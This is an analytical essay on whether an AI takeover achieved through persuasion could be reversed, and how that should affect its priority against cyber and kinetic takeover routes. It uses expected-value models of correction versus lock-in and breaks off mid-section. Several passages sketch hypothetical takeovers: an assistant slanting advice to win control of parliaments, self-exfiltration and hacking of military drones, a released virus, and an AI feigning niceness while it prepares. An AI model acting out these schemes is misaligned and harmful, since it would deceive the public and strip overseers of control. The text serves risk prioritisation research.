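# Whether an AI takeover won by persuasion is recoverable, and what that means for its priority

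## The three routes to AI takeover and the argument for ranking persuasion lower

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Misalignment is possible because developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing in goals line by line. A system can behave well in training for reasons that later lead it to act in ways its developers did not want. An AI takeover is an event or process by which misaligned AI gains decisive power over humanity's future. It counts as a takeover if people end up without the final say over what happens to them. It could take a day or twenty years, and it need not kill anybody.

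Researchers study such possibilities through threat models. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses "threat model" to mean a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. In the power-seeking model, which researchers have explored relatively well, highly capable AI systems acquire power and then use it to drive humanity extinct or to disempower it. Bales is concerned with existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (other writers define it differently). Extinction is the standard example. Ord's other examples are a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship, both of which people can survive but without the prospect of getting back to where they were.

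*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also separates cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, first by whether people could regain it. Regaining control may be "extremely costly" or "impossible". For the first kind of case, Gruetzemacher wants plans to contain the AI, neutralise it and recover. For the second, such plans would be useless, and only work done beforehand would be worthwhile. The second kind might include extinction, but also a future in which humanity survives indefinitely at the margins, so the split does not depend on the number of deaths.

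### Persuasion-led, cyber and kinetic routes

In a persuasion-led route, the AI gains power mainly by changing what people believe, want or do. Suppose one AI assistant advises several hundred million people, including most of the members and staff of several parliaments, and earns their trust by doing the job well. Over some years it tilts its advice. It gives better speeches and strategy to candidates who favour giving AI systems more authority, leads officials to doubt colleagues who want to audit it, and tells lonely users who trust it as a companion that the audits are cruel. The parliaments then vote, legally and with public support, to hand the assistant control of budgets, policing and defence. Human officials and soldiers carry out its decisions.

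In a cyber route, the AI gains power mainly by seizing or disabling computer systems. For example, an AI might copy itself out of its developer's data centre, break into the software that commands a country's military drones, and shut down the capital's power and telephones until the government gives way. Controlling a fraction of the military might be enough. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study by the research group Forethought of how a few people could seize a state with AI's help, points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The study is about human plotters, but a companion post, *AI-enabled coups*, holds that the study's threat models largely carry over "like-for-like" to takeover by AI.

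In a kinetic route, the AI gains power mainly by physical force, which here includes biological weapons. Suppose an AI running automated laboratories produces a lethal and contagious virus under cover of vaccine work and releases it in forty cities at once. Robots under its control keep the data centres and power stations running, and the survivors are too few and scattered to resist.

Each route runs into a different obstacle. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, expects abilities to emerge most dramatically in the cyber domain, because whole operations take place online and because training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. An AI can turn out propaganda at scale, but political influence also takes an audience and a place on the platforms where that audience gathers. With pathogens the sticking point is physical: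 good laboratory advice does not replace materials and experiments. (The assistant in the first scenario has got round its obstacle before it starts, since it already has the audience.)

A real attempt would probably mix these means. Bales, for instance, counts social engineering (manipulating people into giving up something like a password) as a form of cyberattack. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how AI models score on tests of dangerous capabilities, also mixes them. Two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched it in January 2026 (Otto, 2026, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*). The site treats takeover with weapons of mass destruction and takeover by persuasion as separate scenarios, but it has no separate cyber scenario because it lists cyber-offence among the capabilities an AI would need for both. The others are long-horizon planning, situational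 awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running) and self-proliferation (copying itself to new machines).

The word "mainly" in the three definitions means that each route is named after the means that gives the AI decisive power. If an AI uses a deceptive email to gain access to a weapons system, the takeover belongs to the cyber route, because the AI holds power through the weapons system and not through anyone's beliefs. If an AI steals a polling firm's data and uses it to swing an election, the resulting takeover is persuasion-led, even though it involved hacking.

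### Where the persuasion threat model comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among six superpowers that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, an AI could use it to escape human control, win support and get people to act as the AI wants. The list also includes hacking and technology research, the latter partly as a source of military force, so it already contained early versions of all three routes. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. He did not treat the superpowers as rival routes. In his takeover scenario, the AI first prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, then acts openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset. The computer scientist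 Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. If he is right, this weakens every route, not persuasion in particular.

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo considered a nearer-term threat, software that can find the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation and expected slow progress, improving defences and a real but not massive decline in how well societies reason together. In "Risks from AI persuasion" (2021), Beth Barnes put more weight on AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months. Barnes guessed that persuasion, as a problem distinct from alignment, was perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failure scenarios.

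Both pieces are largely about how persuasive technology affects a society while people are still the ones using it. The persuasion-led takeover scenario combines the methods they describe with Bostrom's scheming agent. There is now some evidence about those methods. In early 2025, Bales cited several studies in which text from language models was about as persuasive as text written by humans, but noted that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little impact on elections up to then.

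### Triage

Nobody has the money or the staff to work on every threat model at full strength. Triage, a word from emergency medicine, here means ranking risks to decide which get limited money, staff and attention first. The usual test has three parts, and it owes its popularity to effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do as much good as they can with what they have. Scale is how much is at stake in the problem. Tractability is how far extra effort would reduce it. Neglectedness is how little effort it gets already. Multiplied together, they give the value of one more dollar:

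good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The factors on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the units in between cancel. Neglectedness matters because the same amount of money increases a small field's spending by a larger percentage. An extra million dollars doubles a field that spends one million a year, but adds only 1% to a field that spends a hundred million. Since the factors multiply, a problem with half the scale of another can still come first if it is more than twice as tractable.

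Actual rankings of AI risks are rougher than this. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scores each scenario from 1 to 10 on how likely it is and on how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, then ranks highest the scenarios that score high on both. Martin defines an existential catastrophe as one in which humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential, so the second score already accounts for reversibility. Martin says the scores rest on intuition, and they cover only harm from human decisions about AI, not takeover by a misaligned system. The pattern is still suggestive. Among weapons technologies, Martin finds bioweapons and cyberattacks the most worrying in the near term, because the relevant abilities depend mostly on software, the possible damage is high, and the barriers to their spread are falling.

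Martin does not place persuasion as clearly. Martin thinks a modest rise in authoritarianism is more likely than full totalitarianism, and expects such a rise to be neither existential nor robust. But Martin makes an exception for persuasion tools and the corruption of values, calling them "wild cards which are hard to analyse". In one of the report's scenarios, "Hell on Earth", ideological radicalisation becomes so effective that it permanently changes human values.

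Other exercises do not separate the routes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's views. Its category of dangerous capabilities includes weapons development, cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, and several others, so the category's rank does not show how persuasion compares with the rest. There is also little academic work to draw on, since existential threat models for AI have had only limited serious attention from academics, according to *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*.

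### The argument

The argument for ranking the persuasion-led route below the other two works through scale. It does not claim that persuasion is unlikely, or that little can be done about it. It claims that less is at stake, because people could take the power back:

1. Catastrophes that humanity cannot recover from matter far more than catastrophes it can recover from.
2. Power won by persuasion rests on beliefs, and beliefs can change back.
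3. Power won by weapons or sabotage rests on deaths and destruction, which people often cannot undo.
4. So the persuasion-led route should get less effort than the cyber and kinetic routes.

The first premise rests on how long the loss lasts. Even a catastrophe that humanity recovers from takes lives and brings bad years until the recovery, but one it never recovers from also takes away whatever good the later future would have held. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people within a few years, and the population grew back over the following centuries, which could not have happened if the plague had left no survivors.

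The example of the assistant and the parliaments also illustrates the second premise. After the takeover, the voters, officials and army are still there with all their skills, and the AI rules because they go along with it. A later vote could reverse the one that gave the AI power, if enough people came to see what had happened. People do leave sects and turn against governments they once adored.

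The kinetic scenario is the clearest case of the third premise. A vote is impossible because most of the people who would have to carry out the recovery are dead. Sabotage is less extreme. Engineers can rebuild a wrecked power grid if enough of them survive the winter without electricity, which is why the premise is worded with "often" rather than "always".

The conclusion in the fourth line follows from the first three only if the routes are otherwise roughly alike, which those lines do not establish. If persuasion were by far the most likely route, or by far the easiest to guard against, it could deserve the most effort even with less at stake.

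The following sections test these steps. The first premise depends on what "recoverable" means and on how far a chance of recovery should lower a risk's rank, so the report covers those subjects first. The next two sections address the second premise. One covers what people would have to do to undo power won by persuasion, and the other covers whether a takeover that starts out reversible could end in lock-in, a point after which some feature of the world, such as its ruling values, is very unlikely to change. The report then turns to the third premise and examines whether takeovers by weapons or cyberattack are harder to reverse. Option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open when one expects to learn more before making it, bears on the first two premises because it is a reason to favor a reversible outcome only while people can still use the choice. The final part addresses the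 step to the conclusion, starting with the rankings that AI companies and regulators already make and ending with the cases for lowering, keeping or raising the priority of persuasion.

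## What counts as recoverable in definitions of existential catastrophe

The argument's first premise distinguishes between catastrophes that humanity can recover from and those it cannot. "Cannot" might mean that recovery is impossible, that it is very unlikely, or that it will never in fact happen. In a comment on *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (MichaelA, 2020), a reader called Arepo similarly argued that a collapse of civilisation that people could never recover from, for instance because too little habitable land remains to support a global economy, is much less likely than one they don't in fact recover from.

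The gap between "could not" and "do not" is especially wide when an AI wins power by persuasion. The voters in the example of the assistant and the parliaments could remove the AI at the next election, but it rules by making them not want to. It is therefore useful to consider the recovery probability, r, which is the chance that humanity regains control and most of its prospects, given that a takeover has happened. Definitions of existential catastrophe agree fairly well when r is zero but differ when it is above zero.

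### From extinction to expected value

The narrowest definition covers extinction only. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like its clarity but test it on an imaginary totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts, farming fails for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe was the eruption, not the takeover. That seems wrong, because once escape was impossible, humanity had already lost its chance of a good future and something would eventually have killed everyone.

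*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) counts an event as an existential catastrophe if intelligent life that began on Earth dies out too early, or if its prospects of developing well suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". Under this definition, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, which seems right.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord then consider a variant in which a totalitarian regime again takes control of the earth, but humanity has a slight chance of escaping one day. If the destruction doesn't count as permanent, the definition leaves out an event that people have all the usual reasons to prevent. If it does count as permanent and humanity later escapes, a "permanent" loss has ended.

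Bostrom's wording supports both answers. He calls one class of existential catastrophe "irremediably" flawed, meaning that it cannot feasibly be put right later, though doing so may still be possible. But he also writes that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed", so whether it counts depends on what happens later. On the strictest reading of "permanent", even extinction might not qualify. Bostrom grants that a new intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years that Earth may stay habitable, but he still counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe.

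Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, and he is clearer about what counts as recoverable. A post by the research group Convergence Analysis quotes the passage in which he includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery". He leaves the threshold vague, but he requires that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone and "very little" remain. The post suggests making this explicit by adding "the vast majority" to the definition. Lasting losses that fall short of that would be classed separately, as non-existential trajectory changes.

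Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They propose this definition to replace the idea that potential is either there or gone. The expected value of the future is the sum, over all possible futures, of each future's value multiplied by its probability. "Value" means whatever we care about and want in the world.

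A hypothetical example shows how this definition applies to the regime with a slight chance of escape. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 units before the takeover, and that afterwards humanity has a 2% chance of regaining an equally good future and otherwise has a future worth nothing. The takeover has cut expected value from 100 to 2, so it is an existential catastrophe. It would still count as one if people escaped sixty years later, because the definition depends on the odds at the time of the takeover.

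The escape then counts as a separate event, which raises expected value from 2 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Treating the loss and the gain separately lets us say without contradiction that the takeover was worth almost any effort to prevent and that things turned out all right.

If the regime finds and destroys the last resistance, the hope of escape is also lost, and expected value falls from 2 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe because most of the remaining expected value is gone, even though the loss is a forty-ninth the size of the loss from the takeover. Existential catastrophes can therefore differ greatly in how much expected value they destroy.

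### Judging before and after the outcome is known

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes two ways of judging an event. An *ex post* judgement depends on how things turn out, so a takeover was an existential catastrophe if humanity in fact lost most of the value of its future. An *ex ante* judgement depends on what one could expect when the event happened. Suppose AI helps a totalitarian regime take over the world, and the regime looks almost certain to last. People living under it can't be sure that an existential catastrophe has occurred in the ex post sense, because the regime might still fall.

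Ex post definitions also have odd consequences. Under them, helping a stranger across the road would be an existential catastrophe if, through a long chain of accidents, it led to permanent totalitarian rule a century later. Greaves thinks one could accept this, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome and classifying the act this way gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers.

Triage needs the ex ante judgement because people must divide up a budget before any takeover happens, and so before anyone knows whether it lasted. They can still use an ex post definition of catastrophe, but only by estimating how likely each route is to produce a catastrophe in that sense. As Greaves points out, existential *risk* is forward-looking whichever definition of catastrophe one prefers.

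Greaves also asks what "potential" could mean in definitions like Bostrom's and Ord's. If it means the best future still possible, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would destroy hardly any potential. Greaves also rejects defining it as the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as it could from now on, since many scenarios are frightening precisely because we don't expect people to act that well. This objection is especially relevant to takeover by persuasion. If the voters acted as well as they could, they would repeal the AI's powers next week, so on this reading the takeover would have set them back only a week. The claim that people could take the power back has the same weakness if it rests on what they are able to do rather than what they are likely to do.

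Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, comes down to expected value. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

value expected before C − value expected given C > α × (value expected before C − value if humanity went extinct at once, painlessly)

where α is whatever counts as a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Set the value of immediate extinction at 0 and the future before the takeover at 100, and suppose that life under the AI is worth nothing. A takeover then counts if r is below 10% on the stricter threshold, or below 50% on the looser one.

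The result depends heavily on the quality of life under the AI. If the regime is as bad as the free future would be good, at −100, even a 50% chance of recovery gives an expected value of zero, the same as extinction. If the regime is fairly comfortable, at 60, a 5% chance of recovery gives an expected value of 62, and the takeover fails both thresholds. The second case is plausible because an AI that rules by consent might well keep its subjects comfortable.

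A definition must also specify whose probabilities to use. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has AI technology that makes it impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still has hope, which is reasonable given what they know. If they discovered the truth, their expectations would collapse, but the discovery would not have caused the loss. Greaves therefore judges an event by what it would cause, not by what someone would come to believe on learning of it. By that test, the catastrophe is the takeover, not its discovery. People under an AI that took over by persuasion could be in the same position, or a worse one if the AI also supplies their information about how secure its rule is. Their confidence that they could vote it out would be poor evidence about r.

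Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. This rules out a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, all of whom live in torment, and everything returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, this would be as bad as extinction, even though humanity recovers completely.

### The definitions applied to a persuasion-led takeover

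The table below covers a persuasion-led takeover that humanity survives. Recovery would restore the prospects people had before the takeover, and without it the future would hold almost nothing of value.

| Definition | r = 5% | r = 50% | r = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No | No | No |
| Bostrom: permanent and drastic destruction of potential | Unclear, leaning yes | Unclear | Unclear, leaning no |
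| Ord: destruction of longterm potential | Yes, since the chance of recovery is remote | No, since too much potential remains | No |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: loss of a large fraction of expected value | Yes (95% lost) | Borderline (50% lost) | No (5% lost) |
| Ex post loss of value, as Greaves describes it | Known only later; 95% likely | Known only later; 50% likely | Known only later; 5% likely |

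If the chance of recovery is 95%, the takeover itself is probably not an existential catastrophe, but a failure to recover would be, because expected value would fall from 95 to zero. Greaves makes the general point that failing to reach an almost certain good outcome can be an existential catastrophe, even though reaching it changes little. For a takeover this recoverable, the event to guard against is the end of the correction window, the period in which people could still undo the takeover.

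A "no" in the table also doesn't mean that the loss is small. A takeover with a 95% chance of recovery loses 5% of expected value, as much as a 5% chance of immediate extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from Forethought, objects to treating only "drastic" losses as important. It gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons this century from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% worse at all later times. Anyone who cares only about avoiding existential catastrophe would choose the world government and end up with 95 units of expected value instead of 99. Similarly, someone who ignored every takeover marked "no" could overlook a larger expected loss than the ones they worked on.

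### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord uses "unrecoverable dystopia" to mean a future in which civilisation is intact but there is little or no value. A persuasion-led takeover would be one if it became permanent without killing everyone or wrecking civilisation. Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives examples of each type.

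An *undesired* dystopia is one that nobody wants. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys for fear of the others. An *enforced* dystopia is one that a few people want and impose on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably an example on a national scale. A *desired* dystopia is one that most people want. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include a world that forever fails to recognise some serious injustice and a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

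If the assistant's takeover is a dystopia at all, it is a desired one, because the parliaments hand over power with public support. Persuasion could also lead to the other kinds. An AI might win over only the generals and senior officials, who would then coerce everyone else. Or it might convince each citizen that all the others adore the AI, so that the regime could survive even if nobody wanted it, as in the electric shock example.

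A regime can also move from one kind to another. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, classes *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an enforced dystopia, although its regime has brainwashed its citizens and Orwell's hero ends the novel loving Big Brother. An AI might likewise start with a few supporters in the right positions, then persuade the rest of the population.

A desired dystopia is the hardest kind to notice. As MichaelA observes, perhaps nobody living in one would recognise it as a catastrophe, and it need not involve any sudden rise in deaths or economic damage. That lowers r, since people rarely organise to escape something they like. It also raises the question of whether they need to escape it.

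### Whether a regime its subjects endorse is a catastrophe

A regime that people like could still be an existential catastrophe, however they came to like it. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked better than all the others but was dismally flawed. The people who consent to a takeover are also only some of those it affects, since their descendants would live with it too.

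How far the result falls short depends on one's moral theory. If everyone forever had the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries, many people would be delighted. The EA Forum page notes that a classical utilitarian might call this a dystopia, because humanity could have had something vastly better.

People's endorsement of an AI's rule might still count for something, but its origin matters. The sociologist Max Weber held that authority rests on people's belief in it, and social scientists who follow him treat a regime as legitimate if its subjects believe it is. By that standard, an AI that has persuaded everybody rules legitimately. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a restriction, which he called the Critical Theory Principle. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) states it as the requirement that people's acceptance of a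 justification for coercive power should not be produced by that same power.

*Critical Responsiveness* (Rossi 2024) defends a similar restriction on grounds of reliability rather than morality. If a hierarchy produces the beliefs that support it, the powerful are judging their own case and are unlikely to judge it accurately. Rossi's example is the belief that "father knows best" among people taught it by a patriarchal family. The voters' high opinion of the assistant is similar, because the assistant did much to form it. Like a job reference written by the applicant, their opinion may be true, but it provides no evidence of the assistant's merits.

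Williams's principle concerns coercive power, which the assistant lacks until the parliaments vote, so the principle does not obviously discount the support that brought it to power. Rossi's argument seems to fit better, since the assistant was already judging its own case when it advised people on how much authority AI should have. But Rossi's argument does not show that the regime is bad. It only removes one reason for thinking that the regime is good, so other evidence has to settle whether it is.

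The case for counting later endorsement draws on the debate over adaptive preferences. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey) explains that people form these preferences in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what they can get. Someone who has lived under the AI for thirty years and no longer cares about voting might have adapted in this way. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that such preferences are not autonomous, and *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) describes the change as unconscious. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried instead that people can get used to severe deprivation, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are doing well.

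Breakey notes, however, that few commentators want to disregard adaptive preferences altogether, and disability shows why. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon cites growing evidence that disabled people report levels of welfare no worse than other people's, and sometimes better. An outsider who attributes this to adaptation may be wrong about what disabled people's lives are like. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) goes further and rejects the common view that adaptive preferences are a special problem that moral and political theories must adjust to. Besides, every preference has some origin, and most people get their first language, and often their religion and politics, from parents and schools without being asked.

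The comparison with disability is limited because nobody chooses the new preferences of people who adapt to a disability, whereas a manipulator chooses which preferences to instil to serve its own ends. The evidence about disability is a good reason to believe people who say they are content under the AI, and their contentment should count towards the value of the outcome, as with the comfortable regime worth 60 units. The same evidence is a much weaker reason to think that they have authorised the AI to rule.

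A more promising test of authorisation is whether people would keep their view after learning how they came to hold it. The test cannot require them to know every alternative, since nobody knows that much about their own life. But one could show the voters a record of the advice that the assistant tilted, give them a few years and some advisers with no connection to the assistant, and then ask again whether they want it in charge. If they still did, it would be hard to argue that they had merely been duped.

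After a successful takeover, the AI would control the record and the choice of advisers, and it might create new populations designed to approve of it. People's continued support would then be weak evidence of what they would think if they could investigate freely. Whether they still support the takeover is an informative test only if they can also act on a change of mind, which requires that the takeover still be reversible when the test is applied.

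## How much a chance of recovery should lower a risk's rank

Suppose a funder accepts the argument's first premise, that catastrophes humanity cannot recover from matter far more than recoverable ones, and also thinks people would probably regain power after a persuasion-led takeover. The funder should then rank such a takeover lower than its probability alone would suggest. But the premise doesn't determine how much lower, and discounting the risk by a third can lead to a very different budget than discounting it by 99%.

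The calculation below is this report's own illustration of how large the discount could be. It measures a catastrophe by the expected value it destroys, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do. All the numbers for the two routes are invented.

### The expected loss from a route

A takeover can end in two ways. If people never recover, they lose (on the simplest assumption) everything the future would have been worth. If they do recover, they lose only what the episode cost them. The expected loss weights each outcome by its probability, then multiplies the result by the probability that the takeover happens at all:

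expected loss = p × [(1 − r) + r × c]

The expected loss from a takeover route is p × ((1 − r) + r × c), where p is the chance of a takeover by that route, r is the chance of recovery, and c is the share of the future's value that people lose even if they recover. If p = 10%, r = 50% and c = 20%, the expected loss is 10% × (50% + 10%), or 6% of the future's value.

The loss c includes the deaths and bad years before the recovery, and anything that stays worse afterwards. Its size depends partly on how much of the future one counts. Seven bad years are a negligible part of a million-year future, but they are 7% of a century. But if people get rid of the AI and every later generation is still a tenth worse off because of it, c is about 10% however long the future is.

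### A race between correction and lock-in

Guessing r directly is hard. It is a little easier to think about what could happen in each year after the takeover. People might undo it, or it might become permanent, and whichever happens first determines the outcome.

Imagine 1,000 worlds in which an AI has just won power by persuasion. Each year, people remove the AI from power in 10% of the undecided worlds and permanently lose the ability to do so in another 5%. After one year, 100 worlds have recovered and 50 have lost their chance. In the second year, 85 of the remaining 850 recover and about 43 lose their chance. Because twice as many worlds recover each year as lose their chance, two thirds eventually recover.

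In symbols, correction happens at a rate λ (lambda) per year and lock-in at a rate μ (mu), and

r = λ / (λ + μ)

The formula follows from treating both rates as constant. The chance that neither event has happened after t years is then e^(−(λ + μ)t). Multiplying this by λ gives the rate at which recoveries happen at time t, and integrating over all future times gives λ / (λ + μ). Later sections cover what people would have to do to undo the takeover, which determines λ, and the AI's means of making its rule permanent, which determine μ.

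Only the ratio of the two rates affects r. Rates of 0.10 and 0.05 give the same two-thirds chance as rates of 1.0 and 0.5, although the average correction window, 1 / (λ + μ), is 6.7 years in the first case and eight months in the second. A society that is slow to correct itself can therefore have good odds if the AI is even slower to entrench itself, and a fast society can have bad odds if the AI is faster.

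The formula's r also leaves out how long recovery takes. If lock-in were impossible, r would be 100% for any correction rate above zero, even one so low that people waited a thousand years on average. Few people who lived and died during that time would consider the takeover recoverable, so c has to include the harm done during the wait.

### Two routes compared

This example assumes that the kinetic route has a 2% chance of happening and a 5% chance of recovery. It assumes that the persuasion-led route has a 5% chance of happening and a correction rate of 0.10 per year, which means that people would take ten years on average to undo the takeover if lock-in never happened. The table shows how the comparison depends on the lock-in rate μ and on c, which is the same for both routes.

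| c | μ for persuasion | r for persuasion | Persuasion: expected loss | Kinetic: expected loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 67% | 1.67% | 1.90% | Kinetic |
| 0 | 0.061 | 62% | 1.90% | 1.90% | Equal |
| 0 | 0.30 | 25% | 3.75% | 1.90% | Persuasion |
| 10% | 0.05 | 67% | 2.00% | 1.91% | Persuasion |

If lock-in is slow and a takeover that people recover from does no harm, persuasion ranks below the kinetic route, as the argument implies. If lock-in is fast, persuasion ranks above it, with almost twice the expected loss.

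The two routes break even when 5% × (1 − r) equals 1.9%, which gives r = 62%. With λ at 0.10, that corresponds to a lock-in rate of about 0.061, meaning that lock-in would take about sixteen years on average if nobody corrected the takeover first. At a rate of 0.05, it would take twenty. So in this example the order of the two routes depends on whether the AI would need sixteen years or twenty to make its rule permanent, and probably nobody could estimate that so precisely in advance.

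The last row keeps the slow lock-in but assumes that the future still loses 10% of its value when people recover from a takeover. This adds a third of a percentage point to persuasion's expected loss but only a hundredth of a point to the kinetic route's, because the added loss applies only when people recover, and they rarely recover from a kinetic takeover. Even if this loss, c, were 50% for the kinetic route because survivors would have to rebuild from ruins, the route's expected loss would rise only to 1.95%.

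A shared c of about 7% is enough to make the two routes equal when lock-in is slow. For someone who counts only the next hundred years and thinks life under the AI would be worth nothing, the wait for recovery alone brings c close to 7%, since recoveries in this example take 6.7 years on average. For someone who counts the whole long-term future, c reaches 7% only if the takeover leaves lasting damage.

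### How large the discount is

Ranking the routes requires both recoverability and probability, because the two are multiplied together. Ranking by recoverability alone would put persuasion below the kinetic route in every row of the table, since even a 25% chance of recovery is better than 5%, and that order would be wrong in half of the rows.

When c is zero, the multiplier is 1 − r, so a 50% chance of recovery halves the expected loss and a 90% chance removes nine tenths of it. The discount becomes very large only when recovery is very likely. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% cuts the remaining loss by another factor of ten. If "people could take the power back" means they would do so about half the time, that chance of recovery offsets at most a doubling of the route's probability.

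A factor of two is small compared with the disagreement about how likely AI catastrophes are. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The essay was an entry in a contest that, by Bates's account, treated figures of 7% and 35%, about four and twenty times that estimate, as major updates. Two people who agreed that r was 50% could still rank persuasion very differently because they disagreed about p.

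The premise's "far more" is accurate when the chances of recovery are at opposite extremes. If nothing is lost when recovery succeeds, a takeover with a 5% chance of recovery destroys nineteen times as much expected value as one with a 95% chance, but only 1.9 times as much as one with a 50% chance. The larger ratio applies to a takeover by persuasion only if recovery from it is nearly certain, and the fact that beliefs can change doesn't show that it is.

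People can also lose a good chance of recovery before any takeover happens, through the institutions and technology they adopt. In the example, slowing lock-in from 0.30 to 0.05 would reduce the expected loss from persuasion by 2.08 percentage points, a larger reduction than eliminating the kinetic risk would achieve. Whether anyone could slow lock-in that much is a question of tractability, which belongs with the case for each priority. But on these numbers, a funder could treat the recoverability of a takeover by persuasion as a reason to spend money on keeping it recoverable.

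### Uncertainty about the recovery probability

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is meant to use objective probabilities, but a funder has only estimates. Calculating with the most likely value for each quantity can give the wrong ranking when one of those quantities is a probability of recovery.

Suppose the funder is 70% confident that lock-in would be slow (μ = 0.05) and gives a 30% chance to fast lock-in (μ = 0.30), with c = 0. If the funder considers only the more likely case, slow lock-in, the expected loss from persuasion is 1.67%, below the kinetic route's 1.9%. Averaged over both cases, the expected loss from persuasion is 0.7 × 1.67% + 0.3 × 3.75%, or about 2.3%, so persuasion should rank higher. On these numbers, it should still rank higher if the funder is 88% confident that lock-in would be slow and gives fast lock-in only a 12% chance.

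*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends stating this kind of uncertainty as explicit probability distributions, and uses Joe Carlsmith's 2022 paper on the risks of unaligned AI as an example of how probabilistic methods can help. It also describes a dispute in California in which people used a model to focus the discussion on specific assumptions and aims, after which 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on one plan. Even if nobody believes the numbers, a model can similarly help two people who disagree about persuasion find out whether they differ over p, the speed of lock-in, or how much harm a takeover would do even if we recovered from it.

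Bates disagrees about using averages, arguing that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. A few high estimates can dominate a mean, so Bates would rather say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That is a fair way to describe what someone believes, and in the example, persuasion is also more likely than not the smaller risk. But a funder has to commit money before finding out which world they live in, and only the average accounts for how bad the bad case would be. The spread is still worth reporting, because a wide one suggests that research into the speed of lock-in could change the ranking.

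When the speed of lock-in is uncertain, one has to work out the recovery probability r for each speed and then average the results. The expected loss is linear in r, so the mean of r is all one needs when p is known, but averaging μ first gives the wrong answer because the loss is not linear in μ. If slow and fast lock-in are equally likely, the average μ is 0.175, which would give a recovery probability of 36%. Averaging r over the two cases gives 46%.

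A larger error comes from averaging p and r separately when both depend on the same thing. An AI that is very good at persuasion is more likely to win power and more likely to keep it. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be very persuasive, with p = 9% and r = 40%, or mildly persuasive, with p = 1% and r = 90%. Using the averages, p = 5% and r = 65%, gives an expected loss of 1.75%. But the expected losses in the two cases are 5.4% and 0.1%, so the correct figure is their average, 2.75%.

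The discrepancy arises because r is the chance of recovery given that a takeover has happened. Nine in ten of the takeovers in this example come from the very persuasive AI, so the chance of recovering from an actual takeover is 45%, not 65%. Influence campaigns that people have shrugged off may therefore be a poor guide to r. A campaign that could win an AI decisive power would have to be much more effective than those, and whatever made it more effective might also make it harder to undo.

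### When the rates change over time

Constant rates make the race easy to calculate, but they imply that people's prospects are the same in the tenth year after a takeover as in the first. Continued progress in AI makes this doubtful. An AI that at first depends on human officials might need them less once it has better robots or surveillance, which would raise μ.

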